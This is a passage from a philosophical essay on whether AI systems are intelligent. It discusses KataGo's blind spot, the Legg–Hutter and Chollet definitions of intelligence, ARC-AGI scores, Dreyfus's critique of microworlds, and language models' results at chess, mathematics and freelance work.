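1. Anyone who understands when a group of stones is safe can apply that understanding to a group of any shape.
2. KataGo can't reliably apply it to rings.
3. So KataGo doesn't understand when a group is safe.

One could reply that people have blind spots too, so a single blind spot doesn't rule out understanding. Two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them if one has arrowheads pointing inward and the other has them pointing outward. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed in 2008 that expert chess players who had spotted a familiar checkmate could miss a quicker one. The players said they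 were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first one.

Human players have also never faced this kind of attack, because no adversary has been able to play millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster. An adversary that could might well find a serious weakness.

A blind spot alone doesn't show much about whether a system is intelligent, but some blind spots change how we should explain its successes. A Pong program that fails when the other paddle freezes was probably never tracking the ball properly, even when it was winning. KataGo's mistake about rings casts less doubt on its wins. Its way of judging groups works for nearly all the groups that occur in real games, so it has something close to the right concept.

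KataGo's limited ability to learn from its mistake is a better reason to doubt its understanding than the mistake itself. Someone who has measured the two lines in the illusion can trust the ruler over their eyes, and a Go player who loses a ring of stones will check the next one. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so it can keep losing in the same way. Even retraining taught it only about particular kinds of ring and left it vulnerable to others.

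Someone who accepts the limited-scope claim can still call KataGo intelligent at Go, much as Kramnik was still a great player after his blunder. But every ring in these games was legal under the ordinary rules, so the attacks took place entirely within KataGo's domain. Any intelligence it has at Go therefore doesn't extend to every position the rules allow. KataGo is most dependable in the kinds of position that come up when it plays itself.

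## Measuring intelligence apart from skill

KataGo's trouble with rings showed that a record of wins is a poor guide to how a system copes with anything unusual. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without relying on skill at any one task. Two of their proposals are precise enough to apply to a chess specialist. One adds up a system's performance in every environment a computer could simulate. The other measures how efficiently the system acquires new skills.

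### Performance in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess against a particular opponent. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1.

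The agent's intelligence is then:

Υ = Σ 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the complexity of that environment in bits. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost never has a program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

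Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, which favors agents that bet on simple patterns. They do so because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would count as wrong on an IQ test.

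Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the others, while an all-rounder gets half the available reward everywhere:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Intelligence** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.19** |

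The all-rounder scores more than 190 times as much as the specialist, although the specialist is twice as good at the hardest task. Even an agent that earned 1% of the reward on every task would score nearly four times as much as the specialist.

Chess would need far more than 10 bits, because the program has to contain the rules and an opponent. If it took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 10<sup>−301</sup> to the score. Legg and Hutter therefore give Deep Blue a very low rating. They rank it below a very basic learning program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That program would be hopeless at chess, but unlike Deep Blue, it could learn which of two buttons gives a reward.

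On this measure the general claim is false, since a machine can master chess and still score almost zero. The limited-scope claim seems to get only weak support. The specialist's tiny score is above zero, but so is the score of an agent that acts at random, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

Changing which environments count is a fairer way to test the limited-scope claim. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that the formula still works if the sum covers only a chosen domain. If that domain is ordinary chess against one opponent, the formula measures only skill. Adding variants of chess, such as games with an extra row of squares or exploding captures, means a player also has to adapt. Legg and Hutter expected that if the rules changed, Kasparov would remain formidable and Deep Blue would be useless until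 people had reworked it.

Legg and Hutter's score does not depend on how an agent gets its results. They say they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table like Block's, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They answer Searle similarly, arguing that understanding either affects performance, in which case the score will reflect it, or has no bearing on their goal of building powerful and flexible machines.

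### Whether anyone can use the formula

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody could check for every regularity. They still have useful tests for randomness, and may find better ones without changing the definition.

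Later researchers tried to develop a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg wrote with Joel Veness, estimates the score from a sample of environments. Schaul and his co-authors proposed sampling from games and counting the time a game takes to run as part of its complexity. They let agents practise first and choose when scoring would begin, because scoring every attempt would penalize exploration and scoring improvement would reward agents for playing badly at the start.

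A more serious objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the specialist's game takes 2 bits and the simplest of the other environments takes 10. The specialist would then score 0.25, while the all-rounder would still score about 0.19.

Legg and Hutter answer that switching languages can add at most as many bits as there are in a program that translates one language into the other. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator could change some weights by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the language and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They suggest allowing only very simple languages, and they expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

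This answer is good enough for Deep Blue, since a language that can describe chess in just two bits is obviously rigged in its favor. It is less reassuring when the systems being compared are close. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would rank against learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

### Efficiency at acquiring skill

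Chollet argues that performance is the wrong measure of intelligence, because designers can give a system as much skill as they like. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or supply practically unlimited practice, as AlphaZero's did. In either case, we can't judge from the system's final skill how good it is at learning.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition has four main terms:

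- *Scope* is the range of tasks under consideration.
- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is the practice or data it gets along the way.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the final test goes beyond what that experience prepared it for.

If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. A system also gets more credit for succeeding at tasks with high generalization difficulty.

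Gurevich's dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) sets out Chollet's formula for that difficulty. It divides the length of the program that turns the best training solution into a test solution by the length of the program that solves the test from scratch. If the program from scratch takes 100 bits and adapting the training solution takes 1 bit, the difficulty is 1/100. If training is no help, the difficulty is 1. An endgame table tested only on positions it has stored has almost no generalizing to do, so it gets almost no credit for perfect play.

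Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. That rules out the general claim for chess. It also complicates the limited-scope claim, because a chess program that has finished training no longer acquires skill. The method that trained it is the better candidate for intelligence. AlphaZero's training method needed very little prior knowledge but far more games than any grandmaster has played. The game count leaves out one advantage grandmasters have, which is their years of other experience before they learned chess.

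### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles that became known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the starting grids have green outlines on a black background. In the finished grids, the areas enclosed by green are yellow, and those with a gap in the outline are still black. Other puzzles use different rules, so memorizing this one is little help.

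The puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or learn very early. It includes the ideas that the world contains separate objects and that some of them pursue goals, along with basic notions of number and geometry.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden test puzzles. They were probably not typical. It also reports a separate study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on a public evaluation set. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), machines stayed below 20% until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5%. OpenAI's o3 model, which was not bound by the competition's computing limits, reached 87.5% that December.

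ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that combine rules in more complicated ways. Its designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the top score among that year's 1,455 teams as 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

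ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. Each game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels recombine what the player has already discovered and count for more.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 100, so the machine scores the square of 10/100, or 1%. If it took 20 actions, it would score 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the machine can do unlimited computing between actions without losing points.

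In 2025, ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, ran a preview in which the best AI system scored 12.58%. More than 1,200 people also played, and most of their games were successful. The newest models do far better, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative, a *provider adapter*, also preserves its earlier reasoning.

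| Model (2026) | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score in December, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its run of 55 games cost about $26,000 in the standard setup (roughly $475 a game) and $19,000 with the adapter (roughly $340 a game). More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper, because the model finished in fewer actions.

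### What the rise in scores shows

Engineers can't write the answers to hidden puzzles into a program, so a machine that solves them must work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples or actions. AlphaZero, despite its skill at chess, would have no way to do this. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that machines have become better at what Chollet calls intelligence, at least for tasks of this kind. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote logical rules for how each game worked and invented its own shorthand for planning, which is hard to explain as luck.

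But the scores cover only part of Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game but doesn't account for what it learned beforehand. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers can add practice puzzles that resemble the test. A score of 100% shows that a model can learn a new game in about as few actions as people do, but not that it needed as little preparation as they did.

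Two systems built for ARC-AGI-2 illustrate the difference. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one based on a large language model, which scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes one with no neural network, which searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by core knowledge its designers built in. It solved only 13.33% of a public set of puzzles, but at $0.000035 per puzzle. The first system is much more skilful, but we can't tell from the test scores whether it is also more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because that depends on how much to subtract for its training.

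Designers can also contribute a method of learning. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and rejected. Frieder attributes its performance to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component. Some credit for the score therefore belongs to the person who made those choices. But this complaint is weaker than the one about Deep Blue, because Deep Blue's designers supplied knowledge of the game it would play.

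OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so the scores with both settings enabled are probably the better guide to what a model can do. The standard scores are useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

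ARC Prize is already planning ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether machines can come up with original ideas. Replacing a test as soon as machines pass it looks like the AI effect, but ARC Prize presents the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. It can therefore accept that passing one test closed part of the gap and still measure what remains.

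### Human priors and other signs of intelligence

Chollet's tests assume human core knowledge, so an alien that had never seen solid objects might fail them even if it were a brilliant learner. Machines can face a milder version of this problem. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. A language model may have to find a shape in a list of numbers, while a person sees it at once.

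Chollet chose those priors because he wants to compare machines with people, and a comparison is unfair if one side starts with knowledge that the other lacks. He also says that ARC measures a *human-like* form of general intelligence, so the alien's failure wouldn't prove that it was unintelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids favoring human tasks, but it weights environments by their complexity in a chosen programming language, so it too depends on a decision about which tasks matter.

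Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty also depends on the programming language. Gurevich takes the difficulty of 1/100 from the earlier example and imagines a language in which both programs are a million bits longer. The difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly trivial to about as hard as possible. In addition, no program can calculate the lengths in the formula, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. Choosing a language with as little built-in information as possible helps with the dependence on language, but it doesn't make the lengths any easier to calculate. Gurevich thinks the formula is dispensable because Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it.

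More fundamentally, Gurevich doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, though he accepts that doing so is a sign of intelligence. Others have asked whether this definition captures creativity. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar objection to scoring machines by human efficiency, which it treats as useful evidence but not a definition of good reasoning.

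Learning quickly and learning well can also conflict. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn, and another that spends 80 turns exploring, earning an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1. The quick learner leads 90 points to 36 after 100 turns but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000, so which agent learns more efficiently depends on when the test ends.

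A grandmaster who can't learn new skills after a brain injury might still find brilliant moves in unfamiliar positions. Chollet could say that these moves are the product of past intelligence. Most people would probably say that the grandmaster is still thinking intelligently about chess. If they are right, we can't conclude that a chess program lacks intelligence just because it no longer learns.

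When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet could reasonably answer that it corresponds to the flexibility a household robot needs, which matters whether or not it covers everything people mean by intelligence.

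## Whether successes in separate domains add up to general intelligence

Engineers could try to make a household robot flexible by writing a separate program for each skill, such as laundry or cooking, and then joining the programs together. AI researchers had a similar plan half a century ago and began with toy blocks.

### Microworlds

From about 1965 to 1975, researchers at MIT led by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked on *microworlds*, simplified settings in which a program needed very little knowledge. The most famous microworld program was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written around 1970, which moved simulated blocks and pyramids around a table in response to instructions typed in ordinary English. It could work out what "it" referred to, clear the top of a block before picking it up, and explain afterwards why it had moved something. If told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were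 several, it replied that it couldn't tell which one was meant.

SHRDLU used language, planning and memory together, so it could easily seem like a whole mind on a small scale. Researchers hoped to make limited settings like SHRDLU's gradually more realistic and to combine them until a program could understand the real world.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that successes in separate domains could never add up to general intelligence. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they distinguished a universe, which is a set of related facts, from a world, such as the world of business or the theater. Physicists can study a simple system alone and later combine it with others, because the same laws govern the part and the whole. But the brothers argued that the business world makes sense only to people who already share ordinary human concerns,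 so nobody could understand it first and add those concerns later. Microworlds, the simplified domains built for AI programs, leave those concerns out, and the brothers called them "isolated meaningless domains".

Suppose a programmer writes programs for two microworlds, a shop with goods, prices and a till, and a hospital with beds and drugs. A customer collapses while paying. The shop program can wait for the money and the hospital program can treat admitted patients, but neither represents why the payment no longer matters. The programmer can add a rule for customers who collapse, but will then need another rule for customers who only pretend to collapse.

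SHRDLU had the same problem on a smaller scale. Herbert Simon pointed out that it could identify the blocks it owned by their tags, but did not understand what owning something involves.

Minsky hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough for common sense. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, people who tried to write the facts down found that readers needed more common sense to understand them. The brothers suspected that a child who spends years playing with water acquires a skill, and that there may be no theory of everyday physics to write down. Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching computer science students the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, one of Hubert Dreyfus's main sources.

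### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus also objected more generally to optimism about AI, using an argument he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The *first-step fallacy* is the mistake of treating an early success as evidence that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but has no reason to think that climbing will take them there. Dreyfus often criticized Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the human champion in a match.

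Papert had replied to Dreyfus's early criticisms in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), before SHRDLU existed. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one method failed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and then drew conclusions about all digital computers from how long that would take. Dreyfus also treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some could play to some degree, including one that beat him while his paper was in press. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus judged what computers could ever do by the tiny machines of the 1950s, without considering one with a million times the capacity.

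Dreyfus had also said that AI was stagnating. Papert answered that outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation. In aviation, for example, the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers who worked on supersonic airliners solved specialized problems and mostly couldn't have built or flown a plane.

Papert was right that failure so far is weak evidence of a permanent barrier. Treating it as proof would be the first-step fallacy in reverse, because early results don't show whether the goal can be reached. But his reply doesn't answer the later argument about worlds, which gives a reason to expect one particular approach to fail however large the computer is.

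Papert also ignored his own advice. In 1969 he and Minsky proved that single-layer neural networks have severe limits, and guessed that adding layers would be "sterile". Most researchers then gave up on neural networks for more than a decade. Today's language models are many-layered networks that run on computers far more than a million times as powerful as those of 1968.

### Language models at chess

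The plan for SHRDLU was to start with a small domain and expand to the wider world. A language model learns in the opposite order. It trains first on text from nearly every area of human life and approaches chess with that background, as a person does. If small domains make sense only in the context of the larger world, this order should work better.

Language models' early results in chess were modest. In August 2025, eight of them played a three-day tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions. The winner, OpenAI's o3, beat Elon Musk's Grok (BBC, *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*). Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* put o3's estimated human rating at 1686, about the level of an ordinary club player.

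Kaggle's later contests allow a better comparison. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 11 models, with 40 games between each pair. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. The weakest models often needed more than five retries per game, mostly after the opening, when they could no longer rely on familiar moves.

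Ten of the models also played poker. Eight played Werewolf, a game in which two players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them by talking. Some did much better at one game than another:

| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |

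Gemini 3 Pro, the best language model at chess, lost money at poker, where it folded too readily. A language model's chess results therefore do not reliably predict even its results at other games. Epoch AI likewise thinks chess has little broader significance.

Newer models play better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates a rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. Each model played 32 games against chess programs of different strengths. Both models have since had successors. Other models have done much worse. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), none of the 13 models tested could beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

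In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), Google's Oran Kelly argues that the Gemini models play in a human way, because they rely on pattern recognition instead of examining millions of positions and their written reasoning mentions king safety and pawn structure. That reasoning is some evidence for the claim, but chess books often use the same phrases, and in the atomic chess experiments some models worked out why a move was bad and then played it.

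These models would lose badly to Deep Blue, but they can explain what checkmate is and discuss poetry. That makes them more like the chess player Hofstadter imagined in 1979 than any champion chess program has been.

### Mathematics

Language models have been much more successful in mathematics. Once somebody states a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, proving it becomes a bounded domain. The rules of logic fix the permitted steps, the axioms and definitions fix the relevant facts, and the checker either accepts or rejects the proof. A computer could in principle find any proof by listing every possible one in order of length, much as Shannon's dictionary could play perfect chess. For a hard theorem that would take far too long, so a successful prover needs a good way of choosing where to look.

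In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points have four such pairs if they form a square with sides of one unit, and five if they form a diamond made of two equilateral triangles with sides of that length. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the highest possible number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than this would allow. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

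That November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement related to the P versus NP problem and open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has more than two billion billion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant that takes only a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity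 theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

Mathematicians had failed to settle either question for decades, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training text. The limited-scope claim is more plausible for these models in mathematics than it was for Deep Blue in chess, because fast enumeration doesn't explain their success.

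Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus could accept this, because they granted that a theoretical subject might follow rules that make no reference to everyday life, and because people had decided that unit distances and permanents were worth studying. But they also held that doing theoretical physics takes background skills that may be impossible to write down as rules. Sensing which approach to a proof is promising seems to be such a skill, and models have acquired it without anyone writing it down.

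### Paid work and a simulated body

Paid work is a harder test of Dreyfus's argument, because a client's wishes make sense only against the background that microworlds leave out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as animation and architecture, and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

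Nobody can list in advance everything that matters to an architect's client. But a freelance project is more clearly defined than most jobs, because the client has decided what to ask for and collected the necessary files before it starts.

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of them met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard test results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks and standards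 come from a single organization, and a model that falls short of them can still be useful.

Models can also control a body to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models operate a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from reliable, but impressive for a system that wasn't built to control robots.

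*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests how well models can build a narrow expert instead of being one. Each model has an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people, who had far more than an hour to work on them.

### What is left of Dreyfus's case

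The argument about microworlds has held up well. Nobody has built a system that can do freelance animation by combining microworlds such as block stacking. The systems that can do such work were first trained on data from a broad range of human life, as one would expect from the argument.

Hubert Dreyfus's pessimism has not held up. He and his brother Stuart considered neural networks a real possibility, but thought they had a very long way to go, partly because they lack human bodies and needs. As late as 2012, Hubert saw no reason to think researchers were making any progress toward AI. Language models now handle a great deal of everyday context, even though nobody has written out the commonsense facts that Minsky wanted.

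The first-step fallacy is a mistake about inferring later achievements from earlier ones. Saying that a model completed 41.3% of projects to a professional standard requires no such inference, though a defender could object that this is only a larger first step. The warning still applies to the remaining projects. More of the same training may be enough to complete them, or they may be harder in a way that it won't overcome. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months makes the first possibility more likely than it was, but doesn't show where the rise will stop.

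The unevenness of machine performance supports Dreyfus's argument more than the remaining failures do by themselves. Picking out the key finding among many results, or recognizing that someone else's work is better, requires a sense of what matters. He thought this sense came from sharing human concerns and that no collection of facts could replace it. Machines excel in chess and in the proof assistant Lean, where the rules determine what matters.

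A less philosophical explanation is that developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems when a computer can easily check the answers, as in mathematics. They have no easy way to check whether a report emphasizes the right finding, so models get less practice at choosing what to emphasize. If that is the whole explanation, the gap should narrow as developers find better ways to score judgment. Dreyfus would presumably reply that scoring judgment requires the understanding that models lack. The progress on freelance projects counts somewhat against him, because models improved at work such as architectural drawing even though no simple program can check a drawing for a client.

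### Joined skills or different training

Joining skills can work under some conditions. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a system that connects the chess network of Leela Chess Zero to a small language model with little or no training in chess. They left both networks unchanged at first and trained only the connections between them:

1. The system answered questions about the current position, such as which pieces stand on a certain file.
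2. It answered questions about possible moves, and then about positions several moves ahead.
3. It learned to recommend a move and explain it, starting from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. It analyzed the positions after its three most promising moves. Another model combined the analyses into a better explanation, and Queen trained on the result. The researchers repeated this step seven times.

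Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 during the final step, close to the median grandmaster's and well above those of much larger language models. When the researchers replaced the chess network with a description of the board in words, the rating at the start of that step was 514, the same as for a model that had lost every game.

In positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different one from Leela 54% of the time, so it doesn't just repeat Leela's choice and invent a reason for it. But Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. It scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, which may have raised its own score, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen is prone to describing patterns that aren't there.

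The language model in Queen could discuss many subjects before anyone connected it to a chess network, and the connection added one more. A combination of SHRDLU and Deep Blue would have stacked blocks and played chess, but it could not have discussed customers or collapsing.

The breadth of the leading models seems to come mainly, but not entirely, from broad training. After learning to predict text, they go through reinforcement learning, much of it on separate tasks with checkable answers, which is closer to the old plan of mastering one domain after another. Their results show traces of both. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, but its 164 for software is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The same model should lead in both if the models' ability were completely general.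 Yet the same few models are near the top in many fields, which would be surprising if they had only a collection of separate skills.

### The dispute over general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Whether such a machine already exists became seriously disputed in 2025 and 2026.

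In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. They pointed out that we call people intelligent without requiring perfection or mastery of every subject, and they saw no reason to require either of a machine. In their view, a general intelligence needs sufficient breadth and depth but doesn't have to resemble a human one.

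The case has become stronger since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on a computer. Astra also scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in its most favorable setup. OpenAI said the model has AGI-like qualities and called it an "Alien Mind". Martindale (2026) replied in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that it is capable but has many of the usual weaknesses.

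*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, set a more demanding standard. It compared machines with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored less than 60%. It did well on knowledge and mathematics but got zero for storing new long-term memories. That score is now out of date, but the method still clearly represents the opposing view that a general intelligence can't have large gaps in its abilities.

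Both sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the results add up to general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues can say that people have gaps in their abilities too. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at judging character, and nobody concludes that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. Their opponents can answer that some abilities matter more because others depend on them. Someone who forgot everything overnight would be hard to employ, whatever they scored on the other nine abilities, and adding up the ten scores would hide the problem.

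The comparison with people is fairest if it includes how they work on their weaknesses. A new researcher at Epoch AI might also bury the key finding in a first report, but would probably stop after a few months of criticism from colleagues. Epoch, or anyone else with a backlog of real work, could test whether a model can improve in the same way from the same amount of criticism. A model that did so across many kinds of job would be hard to describe as a collection of narrow skills.

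## Writing motives into a program

A new researcher who responds to months of criticism usually has several reasons for doing so, such as wanting to keep the job, respecting the colleagues who complained and disliking being wrong. Ulric Neisser thought that nothing like this mixture existed in the programs of his time. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes the three features of human thought that Neisser had found missing in 1963:

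- It always takes place within a cumulative process of growth and development, and contributes to it.
- It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that association.
- Like almost everything people do, it serves many motives at once.

A child may take up chess to beat an older brother, keep playing because they enjoy seeing a combination work, and at 25 play for prize money. In a single game, the same player may want to win, impress a spectator and get home for dinner. The chess programs of 1963 had one goal, which did not change from game to game.

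Simon accepted this as a description of existing programs. Development played little part in them, emotion played almost none, and a single top goal seemed to drive most of them. But he did not think the difference had to last.

### Haugeland on caring

John Haugeland made a stronger claim in 1979, writing that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Lemelin, 2025, *Haugeland's understanding*). Neisser had said that programs lacked something that accompanies human thought, but Haugeland held that without caring there is no understanding at all. To follow a story about a betrayal, a reader has to see why betrayal matters. He thought that only someone who cares about who they are, over a whole life, can care about guilt or self-respect, and that only such a being can really read.

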